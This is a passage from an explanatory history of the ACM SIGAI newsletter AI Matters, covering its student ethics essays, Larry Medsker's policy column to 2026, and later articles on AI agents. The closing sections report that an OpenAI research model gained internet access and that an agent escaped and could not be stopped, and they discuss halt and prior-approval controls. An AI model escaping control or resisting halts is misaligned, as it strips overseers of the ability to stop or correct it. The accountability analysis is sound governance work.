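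Rahtz wanted a ban on autonomous weapons before an arms race began, and urged organisations to endorse the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental groups. He thought this might be the easiest of his problems to solve, but his own account suggests otherwise, because countries had talked at the United Nations for three years before they agreed, at the end of 2016, to set up a group of experts. A ban would also be hard to enforce. A remotely piloted drone and one that chooses its own targets may differ only in their software, which inspectors can't see from outside and a government can change after they leave. Still, a ban could discourage the mass production that he thought would make such weapons cheap.

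Rahtz was also concerned that AI researchers had come to see work on long-term risk as silly. Public warnings by Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates had led to alarming headlines, and some in the field had become defensive. He repeated a story from a 2017 conference about a junior researcher who studied AI risk in secret and then learned that his professor was doing the same. Rahtz suggested grants, university courses and more meetings between the two camps. He worried less about how many people worked on risk than about whether those building AI would listen to them.

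Ilse Verdiesen, a major in the Dutch armed forces who had served in Bosnia and Afghanistan, wrote about autonomous weapons while studying at Delft University of Technology. She thought large-scale use of AI on the battlefield was probably unavoidable, so she proposed a way to build human values into the weapons instead of a ban. In her method, value-sensitive design, designers identify the people a technology affects and the values at stake, study how those people see the technology, and turn the values into technical requirements.

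She illustrated this with an invented case. An armed drone is protecting a convoy taking food to a refugee camp in Turkey, near the Syrian border. It detects a car that will reach the convoy in less than a minute. The car holds four people with large objects shaped like weapons, and the drone identifies the driver as a known insurgent. It attacks and kills all four. Soldiers in the convoy would probably think of their security, Verdiesen wrote, while relatives of the dead would want somebody to account for the killing. Aid workers might care about both, especially if local people insisted that the car was only passing by.

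Verdiesen chose accountability from the values in this case and worked out what it would require of a weapon. The weapon should display the steps and trade-offs behind each decision, including its estimates of civilian harm. It should keep the images it used to tell fighters from civilians. Investigators should be able to download any changes the software made to itself through learning, so that a war crimes tribunal, for example, could examine them.

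These features would help establish why the drone killed four people, but they would not have given anybody a chance to stop it. Verdiesen defined control as making sure a weapon acts as humans intend, and she wanted engineers to correct the design after an unjustified attack. Many people would expect control to include a human decision before the attack. Her requirements are also easier to meet for a program with explicit rules than for a neural network, which has no decision tree to display. She mentioned that the Russian manufacturer Kalashnikov had already announced a weapon that used neural networks.

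She didn't test the case on real people, and said that valid results would require a larger study. But her essay is the most specific of the three about what an engineer should do. Rahtz's ban would prevent more harm if countries obeyed it. Verdiesen's records would be useful mainly where countries had already rejected a ban.

### The other winning essays

Dennis Wilson, of the University of Toulouse, wrote about political advertising based on people's personalities. He cited research in which a program using Facebook likes correctly distinguished Democrats from Republicans in 85% of cases. The firm Cambridge Analytica had used personality profiles in the 2016 presidential campaigns of Ted Cruz and Donald Trump. Wilson was especially worried about combining such profiles with bots, automated accounts that pose as ordinary users. According to one study he cited, about 400,000 bots produced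 roughly a fifth of the Twitter discussion about the election.

Wilson did not try to show that the advertising had changed the result, and noted that Cruz had lost. His evidence that personal targeting works was mostly about clicks, and a person may click on an advertisement without changing their vote. His objection to the use of private data doesn't depend on whether targeting changes votes. He wanted people to control their data and governments to require clear labels on advertisements. Labels would do little about bots, since bots don't present their posts as advertising. Wilson also observed that humans still had to turn the profiles into messages, and warned that AI would eventually do this too, as language models now can.

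The contents list of AI Matters' *Volume 3, Issue 4, Winter 2018* (2018) labels the remaining four essays as opinion pieces. Grace Su wrote about unemployment, the subject Rahtz had decided was less urgent. Joseph Blass discussed how autonomous systems should balance the moral needs of individuals against those of society, and Jack Bandy wrote about how people could live with "anti-human technology". The four essays range from four pages (Bandy's) to nine (Su's).

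The fourth essay, Christian Wagner's *Sexbots* (2018), argued that sex robots are unethical because their makers could exploit users' emotional attachment to sell them things. Wagner cited soldiers who held funerals for bomb-disposal robots and a survey in which about two-thirds of robot vacuum owners had named theirs. If people become attached to machines like these, they may be easy to manipulate with robots designed for intimacy. Wagner had little direct evidence of psychological harm, so he reasoned from studies of pornography, whose effects he acknowledged were disputed. He allowed that sex robots might help some people with disabilities if their use were controlled.

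### Other articles on ethics, and a second contest

The student essays appeared as SIGAI was giving more attention to ethics. Between July 2016 and June 2017 it created two ethics officer posts, held by Benjamin Kuipers and Nicholas Mattei, and joined an initiative on ethical AI run by the engineering society IEEE. Both soon led to articles in AI Matters' *Volume 4, Issue 1* (2018), which included Kuipers and Mattei's conference report and a piece by John Havens on IEEE's work towards a standard for ethical AI systems.

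The next issue, 4(2), had eleven items, two of them clearly about ethics. Abhinav Maurya reported on a panel discussion of bias and transparency, and Bianca Ximenes wrote about whether a self-driving car should intervene when any choice will harm somebody. Including these two and the eight essays, four consecutive issues had at least twelve articles on risk or ethics, not counting the policy column. The issue just before those four, in spring 2017, had none.

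SIGAI brought the contest back later in 2018. Mattei wrote the call for entries (*Volume 4, Issue 3, 2018*, 2018). In *Welcome to AI Matters 4(3)*, McGovern (2018) gave a deadline of 10 January 2019 and promised to print the winning essays in the issue after their selection.

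## The policy column, 2017 to 2026

Larry Medsker, then a research professor of physics at George Washington University, began the policy column in the winter 2017 issue of AI Matters. He was SIGAI's public policy officer, an appointed position, according to the annual report in AI Matters (2020). He was already writing about policy on the newsletter's blog, covering employment, a Stanford study of AI's long-term effects, and an interview with Jack Clark of OpenAI. The editors planned to reprint a selection of posts in each issue and sent readers to the blog for more current material.

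Medsker posted about twice a month and condensed the posts into a column of two to six pages. Much of it was links to and extracts from other people's reports, with some opinion of his own. According to dblp, all three issues of 2020 had a policy column. Medsker wrote the May column, *AI Policy Matters* (2020), with Farhana Faruqe, a colleague at George Washington University. It covered the launch of an online observatory of AI policies by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

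Because the column was a quarterly digest of blog posts, some items were out of date by the time it appeared. Medsker's *AI Policy Matters* for December 2020 opened with an item on what Joe Biden could do for science. The March 2021 column repeated the item and still called Biden the president-elect, two months after he took office. In June 2021 the column quoted an announcement that the European Commission would soon introduce a law on AI, which the Commission had already proposed in April. The abstract of a later column no longer describes the posts as twice-monthly, so Medsker was probably posting less often by then.

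### Medsker's opinions and official positions

ACM's U.S. Technology Policy Committee (USTPC), formerly USACM, issues ACM's official positions on American policy. Medsker has also chaired this committee. SIGAI is a separate part of ACM with its own officers, but its dealings with the committee in 2017 show that it had little freedom to issue its own positions.

That year, President Trump's executive orders on travel led ACM and the American Association for the Advancement of Science to publish statements on scientific freedom. SIGAI's executive committee also discussed a statement and asked for comments on the blog. It then sent a draft to USACM for permission to release it, as Medsker (2017) reported in *AI Policy*. The draft repeated ACM's support for scientists' freedom to move, associate and communicate, but didn't mention the travel orders. It added that SIGAI was working on policies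 for inclusive participation and wanted event organisers to share their experience.

Medsker's own comments in the column had no such official standing, but he didn't always make this clear. The standard abstract described the blog as a way to collect ideas "representing the SIGAI members". In March 2021, Medsker wrote of "our Public Policy goal" without saying whether "our" meant SIGAI, ACM or people interested in AI ethics. In the same column he interviewed Eric Daimler, a former White House adviser, and called Daimler's ideas part of the basis for SIGAI's policy recommendations. He didn't identify the recommendations or say who had adopted them.

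Daimler was also chief executive of Conexus, a data company. He wanted the government to set data standards and fund research into data technologies, and he recommended wider use of applied category theory, the branch of mathematics on which Conexus built its software. He opposed starting with regulation. These views may be sound, but they promoted his own line of work, and a reader could easily have mistaken them for SIGAI policy.

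In one post on the AI Matters blog, Medsker explained that ACM's TechBriefs, short bulletins on new technologies, were mainly meant to inform people rather than advocate particular policies. He also invited SIGAI's experts to help USTPC write policy statements and speak at hearings. A SIGAI member who wanted to influence ACM's position therefore had to go through the committee, not comment on the blog.

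### Jobs and national strategy

Employment was one of Medsker's first subjects. In spring 2017, he questioned the common assumption that AI, like earlier technologies, would create new jobs to replace the old ones. He thought AI might be spreading too quickly and too widely for the comparison with the industrial revolution to hold. He cited an estimate that about half of US employment was at high risk of automation, starting with transport, office support and factory work. Such an estimate counts jobs that machines could technically do, so it doesn't predict how many people will lose their jobs. He also allowed for a better outcome in which people achieve more by working with "cognitive assistants". He wanted policymakers to start discussing changes to education, the definition of employment and alternative economic systems.

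Medsker was more specific in an *AI Policy Matters* column on US national AI strategy, which AIhub reposted in January 2020. Among other ideas, he suggested paying people a living wage to do things they love, such as through large increases in federal grants for the arts and humanities. He thought this could provide income for millions of people and would be much better than mass unemployment. He did not estimate the cost. Paying one million people $30,000 a year each would take $30 billion, about ninety times what Congress gave the two national endowments for the arts and humanities in 2020. The proposal would therefore need a new kind of welfare programme, not just a larger arts budget.

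The rest of that column was mostly about national strategy. Trump had signed an order on American leadership in AI in February 2019, and in June the government updated its research plan. Medsker quoted at length from a proposal by the chip maker Intel that the government fund AI research, create jobs and protect people's welfare, share data responsibly, and remove legal barriers. He didn't mention that Intel stood to gain from more spending on AI.

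### Facial recognition and the large companies

Medsker's *AI Policy Matters* column on data and facial recognition, reposted in November 2020, addressed a dispute that had intensified that summer. In June, IBM had told Congress that it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition software and would oppose its use for mass surveillance and racial profiling. Medsker asked whether governments should ban or regulate such technologies, but he didn't choose. He listed possible benefits, such as finding missing people, and the risks to privacy and free assembly.

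He also explained indirect discrimination, in which a program may treat racial groups differently even if its designers have removed race from the data. For example, the program may use postcodes, which can reveal a person's likely race. Statistical discrimination means judging an individual by the average for a group, as when police stop drivers because of their race.

He repeated a misleading claim that facial recognition makes errors of up to 35% for non-white women. The figure almost certainly comes from *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, in which the worst program made mistakes on 34.7% of darker-skinned women. But the programs in that study classified faces as male or female and didn't identify people. The result is evidence of bias in face analysis, but it doesn't give the error rate of a system that police use to find a suspect.

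By March 2021, Medsker had taken a firmer line on research, though not on products. He called researchers' attempts to infer character or criminality from faces bad science. He argued that professional societies could disapprove of harmful research, as other fields such as genetics already set limits. He hoped for pressure from colleagues, laws, more careful journals, and organisations' fear of bad publicity. He quoted the journalist Matthew Hutson, who wrote that American research ethics boards protect study participants, but the government tells them not to consider the long-range effects of applying the results.

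In the same issue he compared "Big Tech" with the tobacco and oil industries. Gebru, who had helped lead Google's work on AI ethics, had left the company in December 2020 in a dispute over a research paper. Google and Gebru disagreed over whether she had resigned. Medsker thought public pressure might work faster than regulation, and he wanted AI to become a self-regulating profession, like medical science or cybersecurity. Medicine is a weak precedent for this, because doctors also need licences and face lawsuits, and regulators must approve new drugs. An AI company can ignore its critics unless it expects to lose customers, staff or a court case.

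Three months later, in *AI Policy Matters* for June 2021, Medsker asked in a heading whether government should play a role in reducing algorithmic bias. He summarised an online discussion at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and reported the speakers' questions without answering his own. The speakers thought Britain had gone furthest in defining such a role, while American lawmakers had concentrated on accountability and on explaining how models reach their decisions.

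The column was still appearing in September 2023. It stopped no later than the newsletter, which paused after March 2024. The relaunch issue in October 2025 did not include the column, but it returned in January 2026 as the "AI Ethics & Policy Column".

### The review of 2025

Medsker is the only author listed for the first new column in the January 2026 contents list of AI Matters. The version AIhub reposted in March, *Top AI ethics and policy issues of 2025 and what to expect* (2026), also includes a biography of Ella Scallan, the newsletter's editor, who probably helped write the column. The column surveys 2025 under eleven headings, followed by a forecast. Its main argument is that organisations moved AI from testing to deployment that year, and that institutions, labour markets and regulation fell behind.

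Medsker recommended clear responsibility for what AI systems do, independent evaluation, better documentation of training data, and investment in retraining. He also defended the decision not to use generative AI at all. He argued that institutions should decide where it doesn't belong, instead of leaving individual users to cope with it. This is a stronger position than he took on facial recognition in 2020, when he left open whether a ban could be justified.

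He cited USTPC in six of the topics, but always using the same general entry for its 2025 "policy products", so readers can't tell which statement he meant. His AIhub biography lists his university posts but not his work for the committee, so readers could take the repeated citations as independent support for his views.

The review is wrong about when European regulation began. Medsker wrote that in June 2025 the EU AI Act started requiring organisations to classify systems by risk, plan oversight, test systems by attacking them and publish information. He added that high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and education, "now face strict conformity assessments". None of the Act's duties began that month. Its bans on certain uses and a duty to train staff took effect on 2 February 2025, and duties for makers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2025. Most of the rules for high-risk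 systems were not due until August 2026, about half a year after the review came out. In November 2025 the Commission had proposed postponing them, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring.

The section on copyright has a smaller mistake. According to AIhub's text, Reddit and the BBC both took legal action against the AI search company Perplexity in June. The BBC only threatened to, as the headline in Medsker's reference list shows, and Reddit didn't sue until October. Medsker also wrote that American law might end up permitting only models trained on licensed or public-domain works. He relied on a 2024 article, but two federal judges had ruled in June 2025 that training on copyrighted books was fair use in the cases before them. Other courts may disagree, but that outcome had become less likely.

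On energy, he used Google's estimate that one prompt to its Gemini model emits 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide and uses 0.26 millilitres of water. He suggested multiplying these figures by 5.9 trillion Google searches a year, which would give about 177,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide and 1.5 billion litres of water. The calculation doesn't work, because Google's estimate was for a typical text prompt in the Gemini app, and not every search produces an AI answer. He also said data centres account for 4.4% of American energy demand, but that is their share of electricity, which is only part of the energy the country uses.

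In the section on jobs, Medsker contrasted a 10–20% rise in productivity among JP Morgan's programmers with more than 200,000 layoffs in the technology industry worldwide, but he didn't show how many of the layoffs were due to AI. He devoted one paragraph to bias in hiring, credit and public benefits, and reported there that USTPC had called for a pause on facial recognition where it could foreseeably harm civil rights.

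AI safety gets about as much space as these subjects, and alignment gets almost none. The word "alignment" appears in a heading, but Medsker never explained the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. He wrote about outside audits, tests for deception and long-term planning, and ways to explain how systems reach decisions. One of his examples of safety maturing was a British proposal for an "AI Growth Lab", where companies could try out AI with some rules temporarily relaxed. This is an odd example, because the government announcement he cited promoted faster planning approvals and shorter hospital waits. His three main pressures for 2026 were economic disruption, the environmental limits of large-scale AI, and "governing increasingly automated systems". He didn't list loss of control over AI systems, though the third may include it.

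### What happened in 2026

Medsker expected AI agents to move quickly from pilot projects into ordinary use, and they did. On 2 December, OpenAI opened its personal agents, which can send email and make purchases, to subscribers paying $20 a month, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (2026). Medsker's prediction was one of his safer ones, since companies had already announced many such products.

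He also thought restraint might become "a strategic necessity" in 2026. He was partly right. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had paused training of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. In November, Dario Amodei of Anthropic announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Both decisions concerned training, whereas Medsker had written mostly about limits on deployment. The AI companies kept releasing new products throughout the year.

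Third, he expected that labels reading "AI-generated" might give way to provenance signals, which travel with a file and let people check where it came from. American political ads made with AI often lacked even a label. Of 220 videos made at least partly with AI that researchers had found by 11 October, more than 70% didn't disclose it, according to Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads...* (2026). Provenance signals wouldn't solve this problem if campaigns could leave them out.

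### Articles on AI agents

The two later features of 2026 were about agentic AI, systems that act towards a goal with little step-by-step human direction. Medsker had argued in the January review that ethicists would now have to judge what such systems do rather than what they predict. His main example was software for managing clinical work without waiting for a doctor to start each task, and his source was Epic, which sells medical software.

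Rohith Nama wrote the April feature, on evaluation, literacy and governance. He developed the argument about literacy in *Agentic Literacy Debt* (Nama, 2026), an article for the journal AI and Ethics, which Medsker co-edits. He argued that AI literacy should mean the ability to govern AI, instead of its usual meaning, the ability to judge an answer, for instance by noticing that a chatbot has invented a reference. With an agent, judging the result may come too late. If the agent has already paid a fraudulent invoice, a customer who spots the mistake still has to get the money back. Knowing how to set a spending limit or require approval for new payees would have been more useful.

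Nama drew his evidence from healthcare, financial fraud and global inequality. He considered the gap structural, so he didn't expect a better school curriculum to close it. This seems right where people have no say over the agent. A patient can understand a hospital's software and still be unable to change its permissions. But a structural gap also limits what literacy can achieve, even as Nama defines it, because somebody has to build the controls and give people the right to use them.

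The April issue also had a report on the AI, Ethics, and Society conference, which AAAI and ACM run together. AI Matters had covered the first of these conferences in 2018.

In July, Medsker and Sumit Virmani wrote about gaps in accountability when organisations use agents in high-stakes fields. Medsker also directs the STEP Collaborative at George Mason University, which published a brief on the same problem at the end of August. According to the brief (GMU CARE, 2026), 60% of organisations in one survey planned to deploy more than 15 additional agents by the end of the year, although many companies had already seen agents make wrong decisions, expose data or cause security breaches.

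The brief describes three recurring gaps. The first is a lack of "binding authority", meaning that most agentic systems have no component that can block, repair or certify an action before it takes place. In a hospital, for example, an agent might order a drug to which the patient is allergic. A component with binding authority would check the order against the patient's record and stop it, replace the drug or approve it. A doctor who is only notified afterwards does not really supervise the system.

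GMU CARE's brief gives the example of an OpenAI agent that escaped on 21 July and that nothing could stop once it had begun to pursue its goal. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that the company has since introduced a central system that can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. That would limit the damage from a similar escape, but an agent can do a lot in 35 seconds, and a halt order is not the same as approval in advance. The incident is also better evidence about AI laboratories than about hospitals or banks, where an agent may have far fewer permissions. If a person must certify every action, much of the time saved by using an agent disappears, so organisations have to decide which actions are serious enough to need prior approval.

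ACM's own position on agents comes from its Technology Policy Council rather than from Medsker or AI Matters. The council found four gaps in accountability, according to Compare the Cloud's *Autonomous AI agents are acting without legal accountability, ACM council warns*. It cited a 2025 survey of more than 500 technology leaders, 48% of whom were already adopting or deploying agents. The White House published a national AI policy framework in March 2026, and cybersecurity agencies from the United States and allied countries issued joint guidance on agents on 1 May. The council concluded that neither fully settled who is accountable for what an agent does.
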